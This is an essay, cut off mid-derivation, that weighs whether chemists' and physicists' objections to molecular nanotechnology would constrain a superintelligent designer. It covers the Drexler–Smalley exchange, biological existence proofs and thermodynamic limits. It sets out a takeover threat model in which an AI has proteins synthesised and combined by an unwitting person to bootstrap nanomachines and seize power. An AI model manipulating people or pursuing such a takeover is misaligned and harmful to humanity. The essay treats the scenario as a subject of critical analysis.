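# Do human experts' feasibility judgments bind a superintelligent designer?

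## The nanotechnology takeover scenario and what experts say against it

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which molecule-sized machines would build products, including copies of themselves, with atomic precision. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and made the technical case for it in the textbook *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has built such machines. Umbrello and Baum (2018) begin *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, a study of how the technology would affect society, by granting that it does not exist and may not be feasible.

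The idea later returned in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some writers expect people to build a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including science and engineering. A few of them argue that it could quickly invent molecular nanotechnology and use it to take power from humans. Chemists and physicists have replied that the machines could not work, or that nobody could build them in the way the argument requires. Defenders answer that these objections show only what human designers can do.

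The dispute is therefore about which designers a feasibility judgment applies to. A feasibility judgment is an expert's verdict on whether something can be built at all, or with given means in a given time. If a chemist says that a machine cannot be built, that may be true for any designer, or only for designers about as good as the chemist.

### The bootstrap scenario

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that learns to design proteins, the folded chain molecules that carry out most functions in living cells, for chosen chemical roles. Commercial laboratories make the molecules to order, and a person who does not know their purpose combines them. The product is a crude, water-based molecular machine that follows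 outside instructions, much as a ribosome (the part of a cell that assembles proteins) follows instructions copied from genes. That machine builds a better one, and the process repeats until it produces molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week once the AI could design such proteins. He also wrote that this was only the scenario he could think of, and that a much faster mind might find a better way.

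In this bootstrap scenario, ordinary laboratory services yield first-stage machines, and each stage makes the tools for the next. Yudkowsky returned to it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay that lists reasons to expect a powerful, badly aligned AI to be fatal to humanity. His later version is shorter and makes a stronger claim. He calls the scenario a "lower bound", meaning that he thinks at least this much capability is attainable, and he bases this on what he describes as fairly detailed analysis of what nanotechnology could do. He also recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without planet-sized computers, and says he hears this less since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program. He is right that the old doubt has held up poorly, but inventing a set of new proteins that work together as a factory is harder than predicting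 the shape of a given protein, as AlphaFold 2 does.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that their wider case does not depend on the nanotechnology scenario, and the takeover story in the book itself does not assume atomically precise manufacturing. Even a complete refutation of the bootstrap scenario would therefore not refute their main thesis. Nanotechnology is still worth examining because experts in the subject have raised detailed objections there to the claim that a superintelligence would find a way.

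### Mechanosynthesis and diamondoid

In ordinary chemistry, the chemist chooses the ingredients, temperature and pressure, and molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random and sometimes react. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would hold reactive molecules in chosen positions and bring them together so that a bond forms only at the intended place. Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of LEGO bricks and hoping that some of them click together. They compare a ribosome to a pair of hands joining ready-made LEGO sets, and say mechanosynthesis would let the builder place each brick individually.

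The comparison is good but slightly misleading, because it suggests a machine that picks up bare atoms. In an open letter printed in Rudy Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Drexler insisted that his assemblers would position reactive molecules, not individual atoms. In one operation he proposed, a tool holds a small, highly reactive fragment containing carbon by a double bond and presses it against the workpiece, where it bonds. A quarter turn of the tool then breaks one half of the double bond, and a pull breaks the other, leaving the carbon on the workpiece.

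*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the figures that Drexler gave in his book's opening chapter for machines that could repeat such steps: more than a million operations per second for each device, a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and production systems that double their own stock of equipment in the same time. Experiments are far behind these claims. In 1990 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name by moving 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface at four degrees above absolute zero. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pick single atoms out of a silicon surface and put others back, by mechanical contact alone. Rintamaki, who is sympathetic to Drexler, thinks the mathematics in *Nanosystems* is sound enough to be interesting, but counts only a handful of relevant experiments in the three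 decades after the book.

Most chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons whose carbon atoms are arranged as in a tiny piece of diamond. In the nanotechnology debate, it often means any very stiff, strongly bonded material. Proponents want such materials because a machine that aims molecules at one another must be rigid, and proteins are soft by comparison because their folded shapes depend mostly on weak attractions. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses "diamondoid bacteria" to mean small self-copying machines made of this hard material, which would be bacteria only by analogy.

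### What "impossible" can mean

Experts use the one word for at least three different verdicts.

The strongest verdict is that a law of nature forbids the device. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and Drexler's chief opponent, came close to this verdict on one kind of assembler. He argued that a machine would need many tiny "fingers" around a single spot to steer every atom in a reaction, and that the fingers would not fit because they are themselves made of atoms, which cannot be shrunk. Drexler agreed that such fingers were impossible but denied that he had ever proposed them.

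A weaker objection is that nobody knows a workable design or how to reach one. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a web page by supporters of the technology, opens by acknowledging that a great many technical challenges remain before feasibility can be demonstrated. Rintamaki lists five milestones: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, motors, assemblers, and a first object large enough to see. He thinks only the first has been reached. The assembler arm that Drexler sketched in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, and Rintamaki says people still do not understand it well.

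Finally, an expert may mean that something cannot be done with the means and time available. An expert can believe this and still be fully confident that it can be done eventually. The Japanese silicon experiment had already been done, yet when Rintamaki planned to repeat it within three months, in an ultra-high vacuum at 78 degrees above absolute zero, he used the word "very" four times in calling the timetable ambitious. In the bootstrap scenario, the same kind of doubt applies to the week that Yudkowsky allowed, and to whether an early superintelligence could do the design work at all on the computers that exist when it is built.

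In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2010) makes a similar division for physics as a whole. She separates what the laws of nature forbid, what is possible in theory but impossible in practice, and what is possible in both but not yet achieved. Her example of the second category is detecting a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. A detector the size of Jupiter would not catch one in the lifetime of the universe, and any improvement to it would make it collapse into a black hole. Her categories do not match the verdicts above exactly. A missing design belongs in her third category, while a shortage of means and time could belong in the second or the third, depending on whether it is permanent.

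She counts the limits of the human brain among the causes of both practical impossibility and "not yet" in her scheme, because nobody can carry out an experiment that nobody can think of. A better mind, such as a superintelligence, removes that kind of obstacle but cannot change a law of nature. It may also ease a shortage of time, but only by shortening the part spent thinking.

Hossenfelder also argues that no verdict of impossibility can be certain, because a proof is no better than its assumptions and nobody can completely verify a physical theory. That is true, but it gives the scenario's defenders only limited help. The same reasoning makes the light-speed limit provisional, and few people would plan around an AI that exceeds it.

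The bootstrap scenario requires all three verdicts to be wrong. Physics must permit the machines, a route to them must be discoverable, and the AI must be able to follow that route quickly using rented laboratories. An argument that settles one of these points does not settle the others. Yudkowsky and Soares say that possibility in principle does not show that early smarter-than-human systems could build the technology, and they present the claim that such systems could build it as their best guess.

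### One design and every design

A task's design space is the set of all designs that could be tried for it. The defender of nanotechnology claims that at least one design in the space works, while the critic who calls the technology impossible claims that none does.

The two claims are exact opposites, but they require very different kinds of proof. One working machine would prove the defender right. The critic cannot win by refuting designs one at a time, because each refutation rules out only a single *d*, and there are too many to check them all. A protein chain of only 100 units, drawn from the twenty standard amino acids, has about 10^130 possible sequences. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the many unworkable flying machines of the seventeenth century and earlier did not show that flight was impossible, only that a working design was hard to find.

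It is just as much a mistake to conclude that some design works because no one has shown that every design fails. All of them may fail for reasons that no one has yet found. The blog *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007) relays a second-hand, unsourced claim that Drexler took the lack of a refutation as proof that his ideas were feasible. If he did, it says, he committed the fallacy of arguing from ignorance.

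Both sides of the printed exchange show a trace of the error. Drexler remarked that Smalley's attack on fingers might make an observer suspect that nobody had found a valid criticism of Drexler's work. Smalley had granted that he and Drexler agreed on ruling out only the finger type "in the infinity of all conceivable ideas". But he ended by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as tacit agreement that the idea could not work.

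Some defenders argue instead from the size of the design space. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, whose writer claims little knowledge of physics, argues that any proof of impossibility would have to be very robust, because a designer with so many options could probably get around most plausible-looking arguments. The demand for a robust proof is fair, but a large design space may still contain no working designs. There are also unlimited designs for perpetual-motion machines, and physicists dismiss them all without looking at the drawings, because each machine would have to create energy from nothing.

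The physicists can do this because their objection is general, meaning that, if sound, it rules out every design for the task. A design-specific objection rules out only the designs that share some named feature. Smalley's objection about fingers is clearly design-specific, since it rules out any assembler with a finger for each atom but doesn't apply to an assembler without them. Rintamaki reports Drexler's complaint that critics find a bad design and use it to discredit the whole field, which would be presenting a design-specific objection as a general one. Defenders can make the reverse mistake by answering a general objection with the claim that a cleverer designer would get around it. That answer assumes the objection is unsound, which defenders have to show.

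Whether an objection is general, in the sense of ruling out every design, depends on how the task is stated. If the task is to build self-copying machines from molecular parts, no objection can be general, because living cells already are such machines. But cells don't show that machines can work dry and build in hard materials, and Smalley's wider objection was to machines of that kind. He held that any tool precise enough would have to resemble an enzyme and would therefore need a liquid to work in, which, if true, would rule out every dry assembler. Adding a deadline to the task allows another general objection, which is about the route to the machine rather than the machine itself. If every route to molecular nanotechnology includes years of laboratory work, then no design, however good, can be ready in a week.

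The main parties disagree about which of these objections apply to every design, and which of those are sound. Yudkowsky and Soares, who build on Drexler's engineering, hold that the experts' objections mostly apply to particular designs, and that a superintelligence would find others, as a chess engine finds moves its human opponent never considered. Smalley holds that physics and chemistry bind every designer alike. The physicist Richard Jones holds a milder form of this view, and his book *Soft Machines* stresses how constant thermal jostling favours biology's methods at this scale. Several computational physicists and experimental nanoscientists leave open whether the machines are possible, but hold that the necessary calculations take so much computing power, and the experiments so much time, that no designer could build a working nanofactory from scratch on the scenario's timetable.

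## The case that a better designer can get round expert objections

Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest version of this case in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they argue from biology and from Drexler's engineering. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* reaches much the same conclusion in a few paragraphs, mainly from the size of the design space. Neither text numbers its premises, but together they amount to this argument:

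1. Living cells are self-copying molecular machines, so self-copying molecular machines are possible.
2. Evolution searches poorly for designs, so the abilities of cells are a lower bound on what molecular machines could do.
3. The design space for such machines is vast, and evolution has reached only a small part of it.
4. One working design is enough, even if a thousand others fail.
5. A better designer can search more of the design space than human experts can.

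If all five premises are true, a superintelligence can answer each refutation by moving on to another design. This holds even if an expert is right about every machine proposed so far.

### Cells as an existence proof

Cells are an existence proof, a working example that shows a kind of thing is physically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares choose impressive examples. Algae are factories about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide that run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. In ATP synthase, which produces the fuel that cells run on, a flow of protons turns a rotor, much as a stream turns a water wheel. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside nerve cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. Ribosomes assemble any protein they receive instructions for, and some of those proteins help to make non-protein materials, such as the mineral in bone.

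Molecular machines can copy themselves, follow instructions and produce hard materials. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* reports that Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler, agrees with him that the machinery in nature proves an advanced nanotechnology is possible.

Reasoning from biology has also worked before. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that all the books ever written, about 10^15 bits of information, would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide if each bit took 100 atoms. He knew this was a safe estimate because DNA uses only about 50. To show how far electronics has since come, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a memory card now holds 17.6 trillion bits in a storage element 0.6 millimetres on each side. On those figures, the card is still about 6,000 times less dense than Feynman's cube. Feynman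 was right that there was a great deal of room left, as DNA had already shown. But after more than sixty years of heavy investment, commercial memory chips still fall short of DNA's density, so even a sound existence proof gives little idea of when engineers will match it, or in what material.

### Why evolution misses designs

Cells would be a poor guide to what better designers could do if evolution had already found nearly the best machines that physics allows. Yudkowsky and Soares think it has come nowhere near, partly because natural selection is slow. A new feature begins as a mutation, an accidental change in a gene, and a helpful mutation needs many generations to spread. If it raises reproductive success by a fraction *s* in a population of *N*, they put the time it takes to spread at about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. Its chance of spreading at all, instead of dying out by bad luck,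 is about 2*s*. They take an advantage of 3 percent, which is large for a mutation, and a population of 100,000:

2 × ln(100,000) / 0.03 ≈ 2 × 11.51 / 0.03 ≈ 768 generations

The chance of success is 6 percent. For a population of a million they give 2,763 generations, but their formula gives about 921. The larger figure is for an advantage of 1 percent. The error hardly matters to their argument, because even 768 human generations take about 19,000 years at 25 years each.

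More importantly, these figures suit large, slow-breeding animals, while the dispute is about machinery inside single cells. Many algae double in ten to twenty hours, so 768 generations take them roughly one to two years. Microbes live in far larger populations, but the number of generations grows only with the logarithm of population size. For a population of 10^20, the formula gives about 3,070 generations, or at most seven years. This is rough because no real population that large is evenly mixed. Still, microbes have had more than three billion years to evolve, so the slowness of evolution alone is a weak reason to think their molecular machines are unfinished.

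The better reasons concern which designs natural selection can reach at all, however long it runs. Every new feature is a small change to an existing organism, so designs far from anything alive are hard to reach. Each change must also bring a net benefit when it appears, because selection cannot preserve a useless part for later use. Suppose that five genes help only in combination, and that each occurs in a tenth of the population. Only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, and sexual reproduction will usually separate them again in its offspring.

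For example, a nerve in the giraffe connects the brain to the throat, but it runs all the way down the neck, loops around the main artery from the heart and goes back up, about fifteen feet in all. The same route was direct in fish, which have no neck. Correcting the detour would take several changes at once, none of which would help the animal without the others.

Human designers do not work under this restriction. Futurismic's *Intelligent design* quotes Drexler's explanation that a designer can make widespread, coordinated changes and can learn from an intermediate design that would work badly if built. An engineer can sketch a poor aircraft and throw the drawing away, whereas every ancestor of a bird had to survive and breed. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the point to the tools mechanosynthesis would need. A molecular arm for placing atoms is useless until it is complete, so evolution would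 be unlikely to produce one even if it were fairly easy to build.

They explain the softness of living material in a similar way. The attractions that fold a protein, which they compare to static cling, are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, though they acknowledge that the bonds along the chain itself are strong. Because the folding forces are weak, a small mutation often yields a slightly different protein that still works. In a tightly bonded material, the same mutation would be less likely to produce anything useful. Evolution would therefore favour soft materials whether or not they make the best machines. If this is right, critics cannot infer much from how little nature builds out of anything like diamond. The explanation removes a piece of evidence against hard machines, but it does not show that they would work better, or at all.

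Jones draws nearly the opposite lesson from biology. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he argues that billions of years of evolution have highly optimized life for the peculiar physics of very small things. He admits that nobody can be sure of this without knowing how often life began and how many rival schemes failed, but he would be very surprised if engineers could do better.

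The giraffe's nerve is a fault of anatomy, so it does not settle this disagreement. At the molecular scale, the evidence looks better for Jones. He calls the cell's motors astonishingly efficient, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say much the same of ATP synthase and the other rotating machines in cells. Evolution could produce badly designed necks and still produce very good small motors. The claim that biology is only a lower bound is therefore safest for properties such as strength and hardness, where engineers already have better materials, and much less safe for how molecular machines move and assemble things.

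### Freitas's artificial red blood cell

Robert Freitas, who studies medical uses of nanotechnology, makes the most detailed attempt in the supplement to measure the gap between biology and physical limits. His *Respirocytes* (2002) describes a hollow sphere one micron across, containing 18 billion structural atoms, that would do the work of a red blood cell. A red cell carries oxygen on a protein, haemoglobin, and stores about as much as an equal volume of oxygen gas at half an atmosphere. Freitas's device would store the gas in diamondoid tanks instead. He took 100,000 atmospheres as a cautious working stress for flawless diamond or sapphire and set the tank pressure at 1,000 atmospheres to leave a hundredfold safety margin.

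If the oxygen in a tank rose in proportion to pressure, a tank at 1,000 atmospheres would hold about 2,000 times as much as an equal volume of red cell. It holds only about half that, because oxygen under that much pressure resists further squeezing, and the tank takes up only about a quarter of the device. Together these reduce the device's advantage to around 240 times, close to the 236 that Freitas reports.

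He presents 236 as the ratio of oxygen delivered to the tissues, but his other figures suggest that it is the ratio stored. A red cell gives up only about a quarter of its oxygen, while his device could give up all of it, so the ratio delivered would be more than 900. With a litre of fluid in the bloodstream, half of it these devices, a resting person could go 3.8 hours without a breath.

The calculation shows that if someone could build the device as drawn, it would far outperform a red cell at carrying oxygen. The case for the tank is fairly convincing, since it depends on the strength of diamond and the behaviour of compressed gas, both of which scientists have measured. But the tanks would be of little use without pumps to refill them. Freitas calculates that a small injection of simple tanks, with no natural red cells to help, would run out in two minutes. For the pumps he relies on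 a design from *Nanosystems*, a rotor of about 100,000 atoms with pockets along its rim. Each pocket catches one kind of molecule from the blood and carries it inside, where a rod pushes it out. Freitas says this rotor could move a million molecules a second against pressures of up to 30,000 atmospheres, but nobody has built one.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede most of this. They note that a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond is also easy to describe and hard to make, and they think it plausible that Freitas's exact design would fail. They argue that someone can doubt this design and still accept that some other replacement could carry hundreds of times more oxygen. That is logically correct, but the calculation is evidence only of how much a diamond tank could hold. The difficulty of making and filling such tanks might affect every design that uses them.

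The blood substitutes made so far are much closer to biology. *Biosynthetic blood surrogates*, a 2025 review, describes soft, haemoglobin-filled particles that imitate the shape and flexibility of natural red cells. *Innovative medical technology based on artificial cells, including its different configurations*, a 2023 editorial, reports that two countries have approved haemoglobin-based oxygen carriers for surgical patients. These products show that Freitas's numbers are a poor guide to which route researchers would take first, but they don't refute him, since he was describing a limit rather than a next step.

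### *Nanosystems* as a conservative estimate

Yudkowsky and Soares regard Drexler's *Nanosystems* as another lower bound, and a high one. They stress that he deliberately made cautious assumptions. For example, his computers work by sliding diamond rods, because in 1992 a mechanical computer was easier to analyse that way than an electronic one. Four years later, Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle studied a more ambitious design and estimated that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. According to the supplement, this analysis was less careful than the one in *Nanosystems*, and someone later drew a manipulator arm atom by atom with only 2,596 atoms, where Drexler's rough sketch had needed millions.

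These examples are good evidence that Drexler did not exaggerate how well his machines would perform if they worked, but they are not evidence that anyone could build them. Assuming that a diamond rod slides more slowly than it might is cautious about speed, but it does not make it more likely that a tool can place each of the rod's atoms without error, or that the half-finished rod would hold its shape. One commenter on *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that the book is mainly about showing that abilities biology happens not to have are feasible. If so, living cells are not evidence for those abilities, and the case for them depends on Drexler's calculations.

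The supplement gives an example of how a cautious assumption can mislead. Drexler assumed that a single radiation hit would disable one of his machines, which made his task harder than it needed to be. Freitas later used the same assumption to estimate how fast self-copying machines could multiply, and treated the result as an upper limit. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree that it was one, because heavy radiation shielding had slowed Freitas's machines unnecessarily. They conclude that his estimate is neither a clear upper bound nor a clear lower bound, because it mixed assumptions that were cautious in different directions.

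### One success among a thousand failures

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that even if a thousand ways of building something fail, a single success is enough. This is obviously true of engineering, but it supports optimism only if there is reason to think that a success exists. They write that "history suggests that there is often some way to succeed" when three conditions hold: the feat is a concrete task in the world, any method of achieving it is acceptable, and it is "known to be permitted by the laws of physics". They support this with Arthur C. Clarke's remark that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong.

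The conditions are sensible, and "often" is suitably cautious, but in this case the freedom to use any method and the requirement of known physical permission are hard to satisfy together. If any self-copying molecular machine will do, physics clearly permits it, but then a modified bacterium would count as success. If the machine must be diamondoid, the material and much of the method are already fixed, and the existence of cells no longer shows that physics permits it.

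The most useful evidence on whether physics permits diamondoid replicators comes from Jones, because he is a sceptic. In his Physics World article, he writes that he doesn't think machines made from rigid materials fundamentally contradict any physical laws. On a page of his blog headed *If biology is so smart*, he adds that Smalley's exchange with Drexler did not deliver the "killer blow" that sceptics had hoped for, although he remains convinced that the programme in *Nanosystems* will be much harder than its supporters think. Smalley believed that such assemblers were physically impossible.

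Saying that no known law forbids a machine is weaker than saying that physics is known to permit it. A single law can rule out a whole class of machines, but showing that physics permits one means showing that every part and every stage of assembly is possible, and that all of them are possible together. For a replicator, each bond must form in the right place, each unfinished structure must stay intact, and the finished machine must make its own replacement before it breaks. Diamond exists, and Drexler's calculations lend some support to bearings and gears, but nobody has given comparable support to a complete self-copying system. The supplement assumes more than it shows that physics permits diamondoid replicators. The assumption is reasonable, since Jones and others who dislike the approach know of no law against it, but the word "known" in the supplement's own condition is too strong.

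The supplement also depends on the superintelligence being a better searcher, as a strong chess program is. The space is too large to search blindly, even at enormous speed, so the advantage would have to come from knowing where to look. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, another online essay, accepts that intelligence cannot override physical law, but argues that people underestimate what ability can do within it. One of its examples is Trevor Rainbolt, who can name the country in a photograph after seeing it for a tenth of a second. Commenters reply that this is a narrow skill, and that Rainbolt himself credits it largely to practice. The essay is a fair warning against treating one's own surprise as evidence of impossibility, but it is weak evidence about engineering, because a hard design problem may have no solution, while the photographs he identifies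 always have a right answer.

### From cells to machines better than cells

This case depends mainly on the step from "cells exist" to "machines superior to cells can be built", which its defenders usually support by comparing aircraft with birds. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and inventors eventually built aircraft that far outperform them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that aircraft can carry cargo ten thousand times as heavy as the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest birds. They add that transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than nerve cells. They think it possible that a superintelligence could build machines that are to cells what aircraft are to birds.

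The comparison does show that engineers can beat evolution at problems it had billions of years to work on. They have done so many times, usually by using materials and power sources that no animal has.

Birds proved that flight was possible, but people had to build aircraft to prove that machines could outdo birds. Aircraft are also better only in some respects. They cannot reproduce, heal a damaged wing or gather their own fuel, and they depend on a worldwide industry to make and fuel them. A replicator would have to be stronger or faster than a cell while still being able to copy itself from whatever is nearby, an ability that engineers gave up when they built aircraft. People also had long experience of making metal machines at the sizes where aircraft outdid birds. Jones observes that there is no comparable experience with rigid nanomachines, and for that and other reasons he thinks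 they are the least likely route to an advanced nanotechnology.

The same difficulty came up about a different machine in comments on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*. One commenter argued that animals prove an industry could double in one to three days, with remote-controlled "biorobots" as its workers. Another replied that the proof of concept shows much less than this, because no real fruit fly has been as sophisticated as the scheme would require. Proof that each ability exists somewhere doesn't automatically show that the abilities can be combined.

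Cells prove more than that cells are possible. They also prove that certain general obstacles, such as the constant jostling of molecules or the difficulty of copying a complicated machine accurately, are not fatal. The more a design resembles a cell, the more of this evidence applies to it. Nearly all of it applies to an improved ribosome that works in water and handles a few extra building blocks, but very little applies to a dry factory made of diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares propose to start with designs close to the cell, using ribosomes to make the first tools, and to move away from biology in stages. This makes the early stages easier to believe in, but each later stage has less support from biology and needs other evidence.

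*If Drexler Is Wrong* tries to avoid this problem by putting the burden of proof on the critics. It would give up Drexler's machines only if a broad consensus of physicists held that those designs, and everything sufficiently similar, were impossible. It says this would in practice mean a proof that biology is close to optimal in every important respect. That standard requires critics to prove more than they claim. Someone can believe that dry diamond machines will never work and still think biology is far from optimal, because they expect engineers to make much better proteins, or new machines that work in water.

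### Doing without nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Soares do not rest their wider case on any of this. They guess that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology, because they see the task as mostly one of thinking and do not expect the testing to take very long, but they say that humanity would lose even if nanotechnology were impossible. The takeover in their book does not use it, but molecular machines appear in Chapter 9, which ends the story by imagining technology close to its physical limits. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* lists artificial ribosomes and "tiny molecular machines" among the chapter's speculative technologies.

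*If Drexler Is Wrong* similarly offers two fallbacks. If hard nanomachines fail, the writer says, an AI could design organisms that build large machines from plans stored in their DNA. If that fails too, it could use ordinary robotic factories that make more robotic factories. He cites an estimate by the engineer Carl Feynman that such factories could double in about five weeks. A commenter guessed that in a much simpler case, a machine shop copying most of its own equipment, a single copy would take around five years.

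This last fallback is much harder to dismiss on physical grounds, since people already build every kind of part in a robotic factory. But it lacks much of what made nanotechnology so alarming in the original scenario, because factories need mines, power and transport, and people would notice them. Another commenter suggests that if a slightly superhuman AI had nothing better than robotic factories, humans might get two or three attempts at making it safe.

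## The case that physics and chemistry bind every designer

Nobody in the debate denies that a superintelligence would have to obey the same physical laws as everyone else. The critics argue that some obstacles to molecular nanotechnology come from those laws, or from the chemistry that follows from them, so a better designer would face those obstacles too.

### Limits nobody disputes

No machine can use more energy than it takes in. Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" would live on sunlight and on atoms from the air, so the available light would limit how fast they could grow. Full sunlight delivers about a billionth of a watt to a surface one micron square. Making a solid micron-wide cube of diamond from carbon dioxide takes at least 1.2 × 10^-7 joules, so the cube would need about two minutes of full sun to collect enough energy to copy itself. That limit holds for every designer, but it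 offers little reassurance because it allows faster copying than that of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium that takes about twenty minutes to double in good conditions.

The Carnot limit applies to engines that run on heat. An engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*_h and gives off waste heat at *T*_c can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*_c/*T*_h of the heat into work, which is half for an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin. Hardly any proposed nanomachine is a heat engine. A muscle cell has practically the same temperature throughout, so a heat engine inside it could do almost no work. Muscles instead use molecular motors that run on chemical fuel, and nanomachines could run on chemical fuel or electricity.

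Physics also limits computing, because erasing one bit of information releases at least *k*_B·*T*·ln 2 of heat, where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The figures that Rintamaki copies from *Nanosystems* include logic gates that release less than 10^-21 joules per switch, about a third of the limit. These gates don't violate the limit, because it applies only to erasure, and a gate can switch without erasing anything if its output preserves enough information to reconstruct its input. The limit therefore restricts which gates a designer can use to release so little heat, but it doesn't rule out a computer built from them.

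The physicist Jeremy England has derived the minimum heat that a self-copying system must give off, given its growth rate, durability and internal order. He estimates that *E. coli* gives off less than six times that minimum. If he is right, no designer could cut the bacterium's heat output sixfold without changing one of those properties. This limit leaves open whether a replicator can be dry or made of diamond.

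The disputed objections concern particular jobs that a nanomachine would have to do, such as placing an atom or keeping water out.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley first attacked Drexler's robots in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), where he predicted that they would "never" arrive. Finney's mailing-list post *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics* (2001) reproduces much of his reasoning. The electrons that bond one atom to another respond to every atom nearby, so a machine that inserts a new atom must also control its neighbours. Smalley therefore thought an assembler would need many fingers, and that they would be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across. The fingers would also be too sticky, because the atom they carried would bond to them and often fail to come off at the right spot. He called both problems fundamental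 and said neither could be avoided.

Freitas and Merkle replied in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that many reactions involve only two reactants. One can sit on a surface while a single arm brings the other, and researchers had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose sharp tip can move single molecules. If that was still too cramped, ordinary chemistry could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and the arms would only have to join them. Ribosomes similarly join amino acids that arrive ready-made. In a second open letter, published by the Foresight Institute, Drexler added that the goal was to control where each atom ends up in the product, which chemists and cells already do without gripping all the neighbouring atoms.

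In the 2003 exchange printed in Baum, Smalley argued that moving whole molecules would make control harder, because each molecule has several atoms to control. Drexler answered that those atoms stay bonded to one another, so they don't each need a separate finger to hold them. He was right, so the fat fingers objection still applies only to particular designs.

The sticky fingers objection also depends on the design, but it has more force. Whether an atom leaves the tool depends on how strongly it bonds to the tool and to the workpiece, and that varies between materials. Smalley would have had to show that the atom stays stuck for every useful pair of materials. Freitas and Merkle point out that ribosomes release the molecules they handle, and Drexler's carbon-placing tool twists to break half of its double bond before it pulls away. Each new tool would still have to release its atom.

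In the letter that closed the exchange, Smalley made a better argument. He compared Drexler's chemistry to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He agreed that an arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but said it will usually be the wrong one, because the right reaction requires the atoms to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions. Smalley wrote in his own article that an ordinary reaction has 5 to 15 atoms at its site. Fifteen atoms have 45 coordinates, but an arm directly sets only six, three for the position of its load and three for its orientation.

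In the letter that Smalley was answering, Drexler had argued that an arm does not need this much control. Bonds hold most of the atoms in place, chemical groups around the site can steer the others, and holding the molecules apart until the right moment prevents most side reactions. Ordinary chemistry supports him to some extent, since chemists often get the product they want in a flask without setting any of the 45 coordinates. Drexler also said that if a combination fails, the designer can change the conditions or choose a different product.

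Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list". A short list would be a serious problem for a replicator, a machine that copies itself. The designers of a factory that makes one product can choose a product that suits its chemistry, but a replicator must be able to make all of its own parts, including the tools.

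Smalley's reason was the same one that made him reject dry assemblers altogether, that precise chemistry needs enzyme-like tools and a liquid for them to work in. For known enzymes the liquid is water, and he argued that machines working in water cannot make much beyond "the meat and bone of biology", and certainly not steel or silicon crystals. He stated this objection in general terms but did not prove it, because he based it on what known enzymes do, and Drexler's tools were not meant to be enzymes. Drexler had also pointed to chemical vapour deposition, in which a hot gas deposits diamond or metal on a surface without water or enzymes. The atoms stick wherever they land, so the process does not show that a machine could place them one at a time, but it does show that useful chemistry can be done without water.

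### Thermal motion

Richard Jones starts from physics rather than from enzymes. Semiconductor Digest's *Nature's wiggly widgets offer nanotechnology model*, a review of his book *Soft Machines*, highlights that in watery surroundings at the nanoscale, everything moves constantly and surfaces stick together. In Physics World, Jones adds that liquids behave as if they were much thicker at small scales. The Reynolds number compares an object's momentum with the fluid's drag on it. It equals the object's size times its speed, divided by the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its density. For a 100-metre submarine moving at 10 metres a second, it is about a billion. For a one-micron device moving ten times its own length each second, it is about 0.00001, so drag stops the device almost as soon as its motor shuts off.

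These facts rule out the miniature submarines that magazines often show, which would drift, flex and stick to the first surface they touched. The same facts apply to any design that works in water, but Drexler's factories would keep their machinery in a vacuum.

A vacuum does not stop the machine's own parts from shaking, however. A flexible arm behaves like a spring. Pushing its tip a distance *x* to one side stores an energy of ½*k*_s·*x*², where *k*_s is the arm's stiffness, the force it takes to move the tip by a given distance. At temperature *T*, random thermal motion supplies ½*k*_B·*T* on average. Setting the two equal gives the typical error in the tip's position:

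σ = √(*k*_B·*T* / *k*_s)

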